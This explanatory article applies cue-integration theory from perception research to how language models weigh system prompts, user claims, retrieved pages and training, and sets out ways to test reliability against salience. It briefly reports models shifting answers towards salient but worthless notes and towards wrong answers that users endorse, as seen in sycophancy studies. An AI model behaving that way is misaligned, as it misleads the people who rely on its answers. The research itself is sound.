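# How language models weigh conflicting sources of guidance: tests based on cue integration

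## What guides a language model's answer, and what does it mean to weigh sources?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further on conversations, so that they tend to continue a question with an answer.

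A language model's answer depends on the instructions written by the company behind an application, the user's request, any documents a search engine may bring back, and the knowledge and habits the model acquired in training. A *source* is anything that pushes a model towards an answer or an action in this way. Often the sources agree, or only one of them is relevant. When they disagree, the answer depends on how much each one counts. Research on perception has a precise account of a similar problem, in which an ideal observer combines disagreeing signals and weights each one in proportion to its reliability. The same account can serve as a standard for language models.

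### How a chat model receives its input

A language model processes a chat as a single sequence of tokens, though the chat appears on screen as an exchange between two parties. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running language models, describes the conversion. The application keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. Before the model runs, formatting code called a chat template turns that list into one sequence and inserts control tokens that show where each message begins and whose it is. The model then continues the sequence as it would any other text.

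Models learn what these control tokens mean from examples. Developers first pre-train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on data formatted as messages. The choice of marks is fairly arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts a pair of instruction marks around the user's message, while Zephyr-7B opens each turn with the name of the speaker's role. Either model performs much worse with the wrong marks. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a paper on the effects of role labels, reports that the tokens for the system, user and tool roles also differ between model families. For many models, the template ends with tokens that open the assistant's reply. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

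OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, distinguishes five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a search engine. Many other chat formats have no separate developer role and put all the opening directions under "system". *System prompt* is the common name for those opening directions, whichever company wrote them. (OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, comparing the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged the new one similar in philosophy and in practice.)

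Tool outputs enter the sequence partway through. The model generates a message to a tool, such as a search query. The application runs the search, appends the result to the conversation as a new message, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This can happen many times before the model ends its turn. The application may also retrieve documents before the model generates anything, by searching a collection and pasting the passages it finds into the prompt.

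Role marks are therefore only a rough guide to where text came from. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for such inputs, lists tool results under both the user and tool roles, and OpenAI likewise describes the user role as a catch-all for data that someone wants to give the model. The same web page can arrive as a tool message in one application and inside a user message in another. Developers can insert "assistant" messages that the model never generated, or write the first words of a reply and have the model finish it. ChatGPT also shortens conversations that are too long for the model to process, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts are gone.

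The model therefore has only text and marks to work with. The sequence doesn't include a figure for how often a given web page is right. To rely more on good sources than on bad ones, a model has to infer the difference from the text, the marks around it, and what it learned in training.

Training is also a source of guidance, although it adds no message to the conversation. It sets the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the model computes from its input. Training gives a model *parametric knowledge*, the facts it can state without being given a document, and also something closer to character or policy. For example, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes at length the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. Anthropic uses it in training and reports that its content directly shapes what Claude does, but acknowledges that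 the behaviour does not always match the intention. Training therefore supplies an answer of its own and also determines how strongly the model responds to everything in the prompt.

### A museum's closing time

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) gives an everyday example of conflicting sources. An assistant states a museum's closing time correctly. A web search then returns a page with a different time and a claim that someone has "verified" it, and the assistant changes its answer. The search was supposed to keep the answer factual, but it introduced the error even though the search tool worked correctly.

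With a few invented details, the example can include all four kinds of source. Suppose a city runs a chat assistant for visitors, and one asks when the museum closes on Thursday.

| Kind of source | How it reaches the model | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Opening message | "You are a guide for visitors. Answer in one sentence." |
| User | User message | The question, plus "I think it's seven" |
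| Retrieved text and tool outputs | Tool message, or text pasted into the prompt | A web page that lists five o'clock |
| Training | The model's parameters | Six o'clock, the answer the model gives with no search and no hint |

The assistant has one sentence in which to give a time. The best reply might well be to mention the disagreement and suggest calling the museum, but the assistant would still have to decide which time to put first and how much doubt to express.

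Saying that a model *weighs* these sources describes how much each one affects the answer. It does not imply that the model compares them the way a person would. If removing the web page from the prompt changes the answer from five back to six, the page had a good deal of influence, and if the answer stays the same, it had little. The shift can also be partial. A model might give six o'clock a probability of 80% without the page and 55% with it, and a reader who saw only the final answer, still "six", would not notice the change.

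### Cues, reliability and salience

Each of the three times is a signal about when the museum really closes, and each may be wrong. A *cue* is a source treated in this way, as a noisy signal about the right answer. The user's "seven" and the page's "five" are both cues. The model's own "six" can count as one too, although it can't be removed by editing the prompt. A *cue conflict* is an experimental condition in which a researcher makes two cues support different answers. In the museum example, a researcher could create one by taking a question to which the model already answers "six" and adding a page that lists five. Conflict is useful because if the page and the model's training both point to six, the answer will be six whichever of them had the greater effect.

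*Reliability* is how accurately a cue indicates the truth. For a claim, such as a closing time, it is the chance that the claim is correct. For a numerical estimate, it is the inverse of the variance, which measures how widely the source's estimates scatter. Suppose two people estimate the wait in the queue outside the museum, and both are right on average. The first is typically off by 5 minutes (a standard deviation of 5, so a variance of 25) and the second by 10 (a variance of 100). The first person's typical error is half the second's, but their reliability is four times as high (1/25 versus 1/100).

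Reliability describes a source's record over many cases, so a reliable source can still be wrong in a single case. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, use the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct result is 127. A calculator is about as reliable as a source can be, and a quick check of the last digit would miss this error because both numbers end in 7. The model has to use the figure, reject it or redo the calculation.

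The same source can also be reliable on one question and unreliable on another. A model's training may be an excellent guide to the museum's street but a poor guide to its hours, because museums seldom move but do change their hours, sometimes after the model's training has ended. The user's reliability depends largely on how they know the answer. "I think it's seven" is weak evidence, but a user who is standing at the entrance and copying the sign is probably the best source in the conversation.

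*Salience* is how strongly a cue stands out because of its position, wording, repetition, format or label, regardless of how reliable it is. Two versions of the museum's web page show how widely a cue's salience and reliability can differ.

In the first version, the museum closes at six. The page that lists five is an unreliable cue because it belongs to a travel directory that copied its hours from an old guidebook and has not updated them since. The cue is still salient, because the page has a "VERIFIED OPENING TIMES" banner, repeats the time in three places, and comes last in the prompt. In the second version, the museum changed its closing time to five last month, after the model's training ended. The only evidence of the change is a highly reliable but easily missed sentence near the bottom of the museum's own site, unformatted, between paragraphs on cloakrooms and group bookings, in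 the middle of a long set of search results.

In both versions a document supports five and the model's training supports six, but the correct answer differs. A model that always followed documents would get the first version wrong, and one that always relied on its training would get the second wrong. To answer both correctly, a model would have to respond to the difference between a stale directory and a museum's own notice.

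Salience and reliability are harder to separate outside invented examples, because they often go together. Museums tend to put correct hours where visitors will find them. A "verified" badge may mean that somebody checked the page, and if pages with the badge are right more often than pages without it, the badge is evidence and should count. Salience, as defined here, covers only the part of a cue's influence that would persist even if prominent or official-sounding pages were no more accurate than the rest.

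### Log-odds

Percentages are an awkward unit for influence. A page that raises a model's confidence from 50% to 59% and another that raises it from 90% to 99% both add nine percentage points, but the second has a much larger effect because it cuts the remaining chance of error from one in ten to one in a hundred. *Log-odds* reflect this difference. For a probability p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 1.4, 90% about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. Probabilities below 50% become negative, so 20% is about −1.4. On this scale, moving from 50% to 59% adds less than 0.4, while moving from 90% to 99% adds 2.4.

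A second advantage of the log-odds scale is that independent pieces of evidence can be added together. Suppose the museum closes at either five or six, and the user has offered no guess. Before the search, the model gives six o'clock a probability of 80%. This is its *prior*, the distribution over answers before the cue arrives. In log-odds, the prior is 1.39 in favour of six. The search then returns a page that lists five, from a kind of site that is right nine times in ten whichever hour is true. The page adds −2.20, which brings the total to −0.81. That is a probability of about 31% for six, so five is now the better answer. If the page had come from a directory that is right only six times in ten, it would have added −0.41, leaving a total of 0.98 and a probability of about 73% for six.

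These totals are what an *ideal observer* would reach, a calculated benchmark that combines all the available cues by the rules of probability. The banner and the capital letters affect the totals only if they change the estimate of how often such pages are right. Adding the cues in full also assumes that they are independent. If the user's belief came from the same directory, the two cues would share their errors, and adding both in full would count one piece of evidence twice.

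### Reliability or salience

Some sources, such as the museum's notice, offer evidence about what is true, while others, such as a system prompt that limits the reply to one sentence, give instructions. An instruction cannot be correct or incorrect the way a closing time can, so OpenAI ranks instructions by the authority of whoever issued them rather than by reliability.

When sources of evidence disagree, a source's influence may depend on its reliability or its salience. In the museum example, if influence follows reliability, the model should rely less on the directory once it is told that the hours come from an old guidebook, and moving the museum's own notice from the bottom of the page to the top should make no difference. If influence follows salience, moving the notice should change the answer, and the guidebook's age should have little effect.

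## What does optimal weighting look like, and do people achieve it?

A short calculation shows how much influence an ideal observer gives each cue. People come close to that amount in many simple tasks involving sight, touch and hearing. In other tasks they rely too heavily on one sense, and they usually give too little weight to advice.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side. Both are right on average, but one typically errs by 1 degree and the other by 2, so their variances are 1 and 4. Their errors are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The better thermometer reads 10 and the worse one reads 12.

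A weighted average of the two readings has the form w × 10 + (1 − w) × 12, where w is the weight on the better thermometer. Because the errors are independent, the variance of this average is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. The best weight makes this variance as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂², and solving for w gives

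w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each cue's weight is therefore proportional to its reliability, which is the inverse of its variance. For the thermometers, w is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The worse one gets the remaining 0.2, and the best estimate is 10.4 degrees.

The variance of this estimate is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, a little lower than the better thermometer's variance of 1, so even a poor cue helps if it has the right weight. Giving it too much weight can make the estimate worse. For example, a plain average of the two readings has a variance of 1.25, so it is less accurate than the better thermometer alone.

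If the errors are Gaussian, 10.4 is also the temperature that makes the two readings most probable, so researchers often call the rule maximum-likelihood estimation. A prior enters the calculation as one more cue. If mornings at this time of year average 6 degrees with a variance of 4, the prior is as reliable as the worse thermometer, and the estimate drops to about 9.7.

### Combining claims

Many questions have answers that can't be averaged. If one source gives Paris as the answer and another gives Lima, the calculation has to use probabilities instead.

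Suppose a question has K possible answers. A source names the correct one with probability r, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the others. If the answer it names is true, the probability of getting that report was r. If some other answer is true, the probability was (1 − r)/(K − 1). Dividing one by the other gives the *Bayes factor*, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one answer is true than if another is. The report moves the log-odds of the named answer by the logarithm of that factor:

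shift = log[r(K − 1)/(1 − r)]

With four options and a source that is right 80% of the time, the Bayes factor is 12, which raises the log-odds of the option the source names by 2.48. Someone with no prior information would give each option a 25% chance, or log-odds of −1.10. The source's answer raises the named option to about 1.39, or 80%.

| How often the source is right (r) | Shift with two options | Shift with four options |
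|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.10 |
| 25% | −1.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.04 |

With four options, a source that is right a quarter of the time does no better than guessing, so its report should change nothing. If it is right less often than that, the shift is negative, and its naming an answer is a reason to doubt that answer. A source's usefulness also depends on the number of options, so one that is right half the time is worthless on a yes-or-no question but quite useful when there are four possibilities.

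When independent reports disagree, each shift applies to the answer its source named. Suppose one source is right 80% of the time and names A, while another is right 60% of the time and names B. If four options were equally likely at the start, A ends up at 65%, B at 24%, and the other two at about 5% each. The ideal observer still answers A, but with less confidence than the 80% it would have from the first source alone.

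### When the formulas fail

Both calculations assume that the cues are independent, that the observer knows how reliable they are, and that they concern the same thing.

An observer who treats dependent sources as independent counts some evidence twice. When two independent sources, each right 80% of the time, give the same answer out of four, that answer has a 98% chance of being right. If one source merely copied the other, the chance is still 80%. An observer who missed the copying would therefore put the chance of error at 2% instead of 20%.

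The best weights also change when the errors are correlated. If the same sunlight warms both thermometers, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the worse one falls from 0.2 to zero. The general formula therefore includes the covariance of the errors (how far they move together) as well as their variances. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) compares language models with the formula both with and without the covariance.

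Mistakes about reliability affect confidence just as directly. On a four-option question, an observer who thinks a source is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, adds 4.04 instead of 1.50 to the log-odds of the source's answer. If the observer starts with no knowledge, they end up 95% sure of an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

The assumption that the cues concern the same thing is easy to overlook because the averaging formula doesn't check it. Suppose the worse thermometer hangs in a greenhouse and reads 30. The weights depend only on the variances, so they are still 0.8 and 0.2, and the formula returns 14 degrees, which is wrong for both the garden and the greenhouse. The 20-degree gap between the readings should have been a warning, because two thermometers this accurate would almost never differ by more than 7 degrees if they were measuring the same air.

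### Sight, touch and sound

Experiments on the averaging rule usually keep the conflict small, so that participants have no reason to think they are perceiving two different things. Ernst and Banks (2002) tested the rule on sight and touch. Four people judged the height of a simulated ridge, about 55 millimetres tall. They saw it as a three-dimensional image in a mirror and felt it with finger and thumb through two devices that pushed back like a solid object. Because the ridge was simulated, the researchers could make it look one height and feel another. The researchers could also make sight less reliable by scattering the dots that formed the image.

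Before creating any conflict, the researchers measured each sense alone. Participants compared pairs of ridges, and the threshold was how much taller one ridge had to be for people to judge it taller 84% of the time. This was about 8.5% of the ridge's height by touch, and by sight it ranged from 4% with a clean image to 20% with the noisiest. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so the optimal weights can be predicted from them before anyone uses both senses together. Sight should have a weight of about 0.82 with the clean image and only about 0.15 with the noisiest.

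The researchers then presented ridges whose visual height and felt height differed by up to 6 millimetres. Participants compared each one with an ordinary ridge, which had the same height for both senses. If a ridge had a visual height of 58 millimetres and a felt height of 52, and it seemed as tall as an ordinary ridge of 56.8, then sight had a weight of 0.8.

The measured weights were close to the predictions at every noise level. Participants also detected smaller differences with both senses than with either alone, and the improvement was about as large as predicted. This gain in precision is important evidence that they combined the two senses. Alais and Burr (2004) point out in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration* that someone who relied on one sense on some trials and the other on the rest would also produce an intermediate average position, but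 would gain no precision.

The noise level in the ridge experiment changed at random from one trial to the next, and each ridge appeared for only a second. The participants got no feedback and, when asked afterwards, said they had not noticed the conflicts. They must have adjusted the weights almost immediately. Ernst and Banks suggest that the brain can do this without explicitly calculating variances. Suppose that each neuron in a group responds most strongly to a particular height. A noisier image produces a broader peak of activity across the group. Multiplying the pattern for sight by the pattern for touch gives a new peak, closer to the narrower of the two.

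Alais and Burr tested the rule on the ventriloquist effect, in which a voice seems to come from a puppet's moving mouth. Participants judged the position of a brief blob of light and a click up to 10 degrees apart. People could locate the click alone to within about 6 degrees, the smallest blobs to within about 1 degree, and the largest, most blurred blobs only to within about 20 degrees.

People perceived the combined event where the light was when the blobs were small, roughly halfway between the light and the sound when the blobs were medium-sized, and where the sound was when the blobs were largest. Inverse-variance weighting predicts all three results from the measurements of each sense alone. The older explanation, that vision simply captures sound, cannot account for the result with the largest blobs.

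Combining two cues is predicted to improve precision most when they are equally reliable. The variance then halves, so the typical error shrinks by a factor of √2, or 1.414. In six participants, with blobs chosen to be about as hard to locate as the click, the error shrank by an average factor of 1.425. Each person's gain was small compared with the measurement error, so the support for the prediction comes mainly from the group average.

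### Deciding whether two cues belong together

Ernst and Banks never let the two heights differ by more than 11%, and they expected people to discount one of the senses if the gap grew large. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, worked out what an ideal observer would do in that case. The observer senses a flash and a sound, each with some error, and doesn't know whether they came from one event or two. The calculation, called *causal inference*, has five steps:

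1. Start with a prior probability that the flash and the sound have a common cause.
2. Work out how probable the two sensed positions are under each hypothesis. If there was one event, a wide gap between them requires a large error. If there were two events, it doesn't.
3. Combine the prior with these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which gives an updated probability of a common cause.
4. Make two estimates of where the sound came from. One assumes a common cause and combines the flash and the sound by inverse-variance weighting. The other uses the sound alone. Both also include a mild prior expectation that things happen straight ahead.
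5. Average the two estimates, using the probability from step 3 as the weight on the combined one.

Across the researchers' participants, the average standard deviation was 2.1 degrees for sight, 9.2 degrees for hearing and 12.3 degrees for the location prior. The average prior probability of a common cause was 0.28. For a sound that seems to come from straight ahead, these values give the following results.

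| Distance of the flash from the sensed sound | Probability of a common cause | Shift of the sound towards the flash | Shift if the observer always combined the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 36% | 1.6° | 4.6° |
| 10° | 27% | 2.5° | 9.2° |
| 20° | 7% | 1.3° | 18.4° |
| 30° | 0.5% | 0.1° | 27.7° |

The flash shifts the estimate more as it moves from 5 to 10 degrees away, but beyond that its influence falls almost to zero. The weight on sight must therefore change with distance, even though the reliability of the two senses stays the same.

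Körding and colleagues tested whether people behave this way by asking 19 students to report the positions of brief flashes and bursts of noise. Each could occur at any of five places, 5 degrees apart, and the students pressed one button for the flash and another for the sound. With four adjustable values, the causal inference model accounted for 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies. A model that always combined the cues explained 56% of the flash's effect on where people heard the sound, much less than the causal inference model did.

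The model also explains a strange result from another experiment, in which people reported whether they perceived one event or two. When they perceived two, they tended to place the sound further from the light than it really was. This is a selection effect. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the light is 5 degrees to the right. When random error shifts the sensed sound to the right, people tend to perceive one event. The trials on which they perceive two are therefore mostly those where the error went left, so the average position they report on those trials is too far left.

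The prior probability of a common cause seems to vary from person to person. The review *Assessing the Role of the 'Unity Assumption' on Multisensory Integration* reports that this prior is stable over time for a given person and task, and that people with a higher prior combine information from their senses more.

### Where perception departs from the rule

Not every experiment finds the predicted weights, even when the conflict is small. In *Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization* (Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin, 2003), ten people judged whether one event was to the left or right of another. Each event combined a sound, played through headphones, with a bump in a three-dimensional pattern of dots. The researchers degraded the visual signal by scattering between 10% and 62% of the dots. In the conflict trials, the bump was 1.5 degrees left of centre and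 the sound was 1.5 degrees right.

As the noise increased, people relied less on sight, as the rule requires. The average weight on sight fell from about 0.8 to roughly 0.5, but at every noise level it was higher than predicted from measurements of each sense alone. Battaglia and colleagues could fit the results by adding a prior that raised the model's estimate of sight's precision above the measured value. They note that they chose this prior using the same data, so a proper test would need a different task. Sight is normally the better guide to location, so participants may have relied on it too much when the image was noisy.

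Alais and Burr, whose results fit the rule better, suggest several reasons for the difference. In the experiment with the bump, sight always pointed left and sound right, so the participants may have adapted to a constant mismatch. Alais and Burr had trained their own participants extensively on the sounds and asked them to imagine a ball hitting the screen, which encouraged them to attend to both cues. They could not tell whether any of these differences was decisive. In a later chapter, Alais and Burr (2019) argue that the senses must first be calibrated against each other, after which the rule describes their combination very well.

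The wider literature is mixed. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed departures from ideal behaviour in eight kinds of perceptual task, including cue combination. In some experiments, people combine two cues but give them the wrong weights, and in others they do no better with two cues than with one. Adults also sometimes can't keep cues apart when they should. When two visual cues to a surface's slant disagree, adults tend to have access only to the combined estimate, and children, who still have access to the separate estimates, can outperform them.

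Rahnev and Denison observe that the successful experiments typically use trained participants, many trials and cues that nearly agree. They also suspect that failures are underreported, since researchers in this area often expect to find optimal behaviour. A laboratory result that fits the rule is therefore weak evidence about untrained people in an unfamiliar situation.

Rahnev and Denison would rather see detailed models of what people do across many tasks than have researchers replace the label "optimal" with "suboptimal". To calculate the best possible behaviour, a researcher has to assume how noisy the signals are, what the person expected, and how bad each kind of mistake is for them. A person who departs from the prediction may have made an error, or the researcher may have been wrong about the person's expectations or how bad each mistake was for them.

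The journal printed 27 commentaries on Rahnev and Denison's article. One defended optimality as a well-supported assumption that follows from natural selection, which favours organisms that perform well. Another, drawing on studies of navigation, objected that the word "suboptimal" still treats the optimum as the standard. The dispute is mainly about how to explain behaviour. The rule can be a useful benchmark even if nobody meets it, because it shows which cue got too much weight and by how much.

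### Words and advice

Martin (2016) proposes in *Language Processing as Cue Integration* that people also understand language by weighting cues according to their reliability, from recognising a single speech sound to working out the structure of a phrase. Martin uses the same definition of reliability and adds that a cue should count for more when it is consistent with the others. The argument is theoretical and draws on research into perception and the brain. The paper reports no new experiment like Ernst and Banks's.

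*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) provides more direct evidence about how people treat what others tell them. It found that people give advice less weight than their own opinions. Participants distinguished good advice from poor but discounted both. They also quickly formed opinions of advisers, and these opinions changed unevenly, which suggests that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain.

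Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured the effect with 30 students and 15 questions about the dates of historical events. The students first answered on their own. They then saw each question again with an adviser's estimate, which a computer had drawn at random from the answers of 50 earlier participants, and gave a final estimate. They earned a bonus for accuracy. The weight of the advice is the distance between the student's first and final estimates, divided by the distance between the student's first estimate and the adviser's.

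The average weight was 0.27. In the study's sample question, a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser says 1830. A weight of 0.27 would give a final answer of about 1885, while equal weights would give 1867 or 1868. (The canal opened in 1869.)

Equal weights are a reasonable benchmark here because the advisers were students much like the participants. A better-informed student should give the advice less than half the weight, and Yaniv found that people who knew more discounted it more. But 28 of the 30 students gave the advice an average weight below a half, too many for all of them to have been better informed than their peers. Yaniv argues that people underweight advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but seldom know the reasons behind someone else's.

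Yaniv also found that people gave advice less weight when it was further from their own estimate. Some of this discounting may be sensible. If you think two towns are 10 miles apart and someone says 15, a compromise is natural, but if they say 80, one of you has probably made a mistake. The reasoning is similar in causal inference, where a large gap between cues is evidence against combining them at all.

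It's harder to justify how people treat several advisers. According to Yaniv (2012), people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If eight advisers are independent and each is as reliable as you are, your own opinion should get only a ninth of the weight. Treating the eight almost as a single opinion would be right if they had all read the same newspaper, but people should discount the number of advisers only when there is some sign that the opinions share an origin.

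*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, defends discounting advice on different grounds. It accepts that people in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that trusting too much can hurt people badly outside the laboratory, and that participants bring their ordinary caution with them. On this view, the students were protecting themselves against bad advisers, although the advisers in Yaniv's experiment had no reason to mislead them.

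## How can a test tell reliability from salience?

A test of a language model can follow the same order as Ernst and Banks's experiment on sight and touch. The researcher records the model's answer without any cue, then with each cue alone, and then with cues that conflict. The researcher also varies how reliable a cue is independently of how much it stands out.

### Each cue alone

A model's answer without a cue reflects its prior, but a single answer shows little about how strong that prior is. A model that gives 1912 as the year a museum opened may assign that year a probability of 35% or 99%, and a note suggesting another year may change the answer at 35% but not at 99%.

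Researchers estimate the probability in two ways. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, calculate the difference between the log probabilities the model assigns to two candidate answers. This requires access to the model's token probabilities. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, let the model reason and answer up to 500 times for each version of a prompt and count how often it picks each option.

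If all 500 answers agree, the log-odds calculated from the counts are infinite, so Guo and colleagues add half an answer to each side, which caps the log-odds at about 6.9. With this cap, a cue that supports an answer the model already gives nearly every time will seem to have almost no effect. It's safer to rely on questions where, without the cue, the model picks the suggested option well above 0% and well below 100% of the time.

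The effect of a cue is the log-odds with the cue minus the log-odds without it. Guo and colleagues found some evidence that this scale is sensible. They told three small open models that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured a particular option. The average shift in log-odds was about the same for options with initial probabilities between 10% and 90%.

### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest way to vary reliability is to state it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes a source whose earlier reports were accurate either 95% or 55% of the time, and gives the source's forecast in one of four wordings. Each accuracy figure is paired with each wording, so that an effect of phrasing is not mistaken for an effect of reliability.

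Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, give a model two sources that disagree, each with a track record. Trusted checks have confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports but only four of the other's. The researchers then swap the two records, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and measure how much the model's choice changes. Neither answer counts as correct, because nothing in the prompt settles which source is right.

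If the choice doesn't change after the swap, the model may have failed to work out which source was better. Zhang and colleagues check this by asking the model about the records in a separate prompt. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no net effect on its choices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and the swap completely reversed its choices.

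Stating a source's record tests whether a model uses information about reliability that someone has already worked out. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tests whether a model can judge reliability from the text itself. The researchers give a source either valid statistics or impossible ones, such as an estimate from 2,400 people with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. The two versions look equally rigorous, so a model that gives them the same weight is responding to appearance. Here too, the researchers test separately whether the models can spot the flaw.

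Salience is easier to change, though some changes also alter the evidence. Moving a report to the end of the prompt affects only its prominence, unless the model treats the last report as the most recent. Zhang and colleagues therefore vary the order of the text separately from the times of the events it describes. Repetition is also ambiguous, because a second report may be independent evidence or a copy. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) keeps the content fixed and varies only how the reports are grouped into records.

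### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a model has to choose which of four years a museum opened, and without any cue it gives 1912 a probability of 0.20. The researcher adds a note in which a source names 1912. The prompt describes the source as right either 25% or 80% of the time and, when wrong, equally likely to name any of the other years. The note appears either once, in plain type, or twice, with the second in capitals and clearly identified as a copy.

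Under the formula for reports, the note should add 0 to the log-odds of 1912 if the source is right 25% of the time, and 2.48 if it is right 80% of the time. The copy should add 0 in either case.

| Note | Ideal shift | Model's shift | Ideal probability of 1912 | Model's probability of 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right 25% of the time | 0 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Plain, right 80% of the time | 2.48 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
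| Repeated in capitals, right 25% of the time | 0 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Repeated in capitals, right 80% of the time | 2.48 | 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The loud, worthless note makes 1912 more probable than the quiet, good one does (0.69 against 0.63). This model responds to reliability, but far too weakly. Between the two plain notes, the ideal shift grows by 2.48 and the model's by 0.7, so the model's reliability slope is 0.7/2.48, or 0.28, compared with 1 for an ideal observer.

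The shift of 1.2 at chance reliability is a separate fault, since the model moves towards 1912 merely because a note names it. Capitals add another 1.0 at both levels of reliability. Given the slope of 0.28, putting the worthless source's note in capitals has the same effect as raising its stated reliability from chance (25%) to about 92%.

These faults partly cancel, so a single condition can mislead. A researcher who tested only the plain note from the good source would find a shift of 1.9 where 2.48 was right, and might conclude that the model gives notes too little weight. With the capitals, the same source produces a shift of 2.9, and the model seems to give notes slightly too much weight. Only the full set of conditions shows that the model responds too weakly to reliability and too strongly to everything else.

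### Rival rules

The example has one source. When two sources disagree, the researcher also needs to know how the model combines them. Suppose note A names 1912 and note B names 1921. Let S be the log-odds of 1912 against 1921 when both notes are present, π the log-odds with neither, and e_A and e_B the shifts that each note produces alone. Several rules then fit a single formula:

S = π + w_A e_A + w_B e_B

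In *calibrated Bayes*, both weights are 1, so each note counts as much in combination as it does alone. *Equal averaging* takes the midpoint between the two single-note results, so both weights are one half. *Fixed priority* uses only one particular source whenever it is present, so that source has a weight of 1 and the other 0. *Bayes with biased weights* uses whatever weights describe the model best. The remaining rival, *following the strongest cue*, doesn't fit the formula because it takes whichever single-note result is further from zero and ignores the other.

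For invented values of π = 0.5 and e_B = −1.2, the rules predict the following log-odds.

| Rule | If note A alone adds 1 | If note A alone adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the strongest cue | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Equal averaging | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Calibrated Bayes | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Biased weights (0.5 on A, 1.5 on B) | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fixed priority for B | −0.7 | −0.7 |

When note A is weak, equal averaging and calibrated Bayes differ by only 0.1, as do the biased weights and fixed priority, so an experiment with only this condition could hardly distinguish the rules in either pair. When note A is strong, both gaps grow to 0.9. In *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, Scarfe (2022) observes that studies of human perception seldom weigh the evidence for rival models, and proposes a way to work out whether a given design could distinguish them. A researcher can do much the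 same for language models by simulating answers under each rule before collecting any real ones.

A model with biased weights can always fit the data at least as well as calibrated Bayes, equal averaging or fixed priority, because its weights are free and the other three are special cases of the same formula. A fairer test is to fit the weights on some conditions and predict the others. Barua and colleagues crossed six levels of damage to a text with six levels of blur in an image. They fitted the weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the answers to new questions in the other 25. A flexible rule that had only fitted noise in the first set would have no advantage in the second.

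Calibrated Bayes is a weaker standard than it sounds. It requires the effects of the notes to add up, but those effects are the ones the researcher measured in this particular model. The model in the worked example moves by 1.2 for a worthless note. If it also moved by 1.2 for that note when another was present, it would pass as calibrated. A full test therefore has to compare the effect of each note alone with the note's reliability, and then check how the effects combine. (For numerical estimates, Ma and colleagues take the ideal weights from the scatter of the model's answers to each cue alone.)

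### Controls

A model may favour an answer because of its letter or its place in the list. The researcher should therefore swap the order of the notes, the order of the options, and which note supports which answer. In a multiple-choice version of their test, Barua and colleagues presented every question twice, with the letters swapped the second time. In 20–25% of the pairs, the model didn't choose the same answer both times.

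Reversing a cue also helps, because a model might favour any option the prompt mentions, whatever the prompt says about it. When Guo and colleagues changed the hint to say that a professor thought the answer was *not* a particular option, the log-odds of that option fell by an average of 3.1 in one model and 1.5 in another. The models were therefore responding to what the hint said as well as to the letter in it.

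Another control is a note that makes no claim about the answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) uses the sentence "This question was selected from an evaluation set." *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) includes prompts in which the user claims to be a child or a professor but favours no answer. Across 56 models, these prompts changed fewer than 1% of correct answers, while prompts that endorsed a wrong answer changed between 17% and 55%, depending on the wording.

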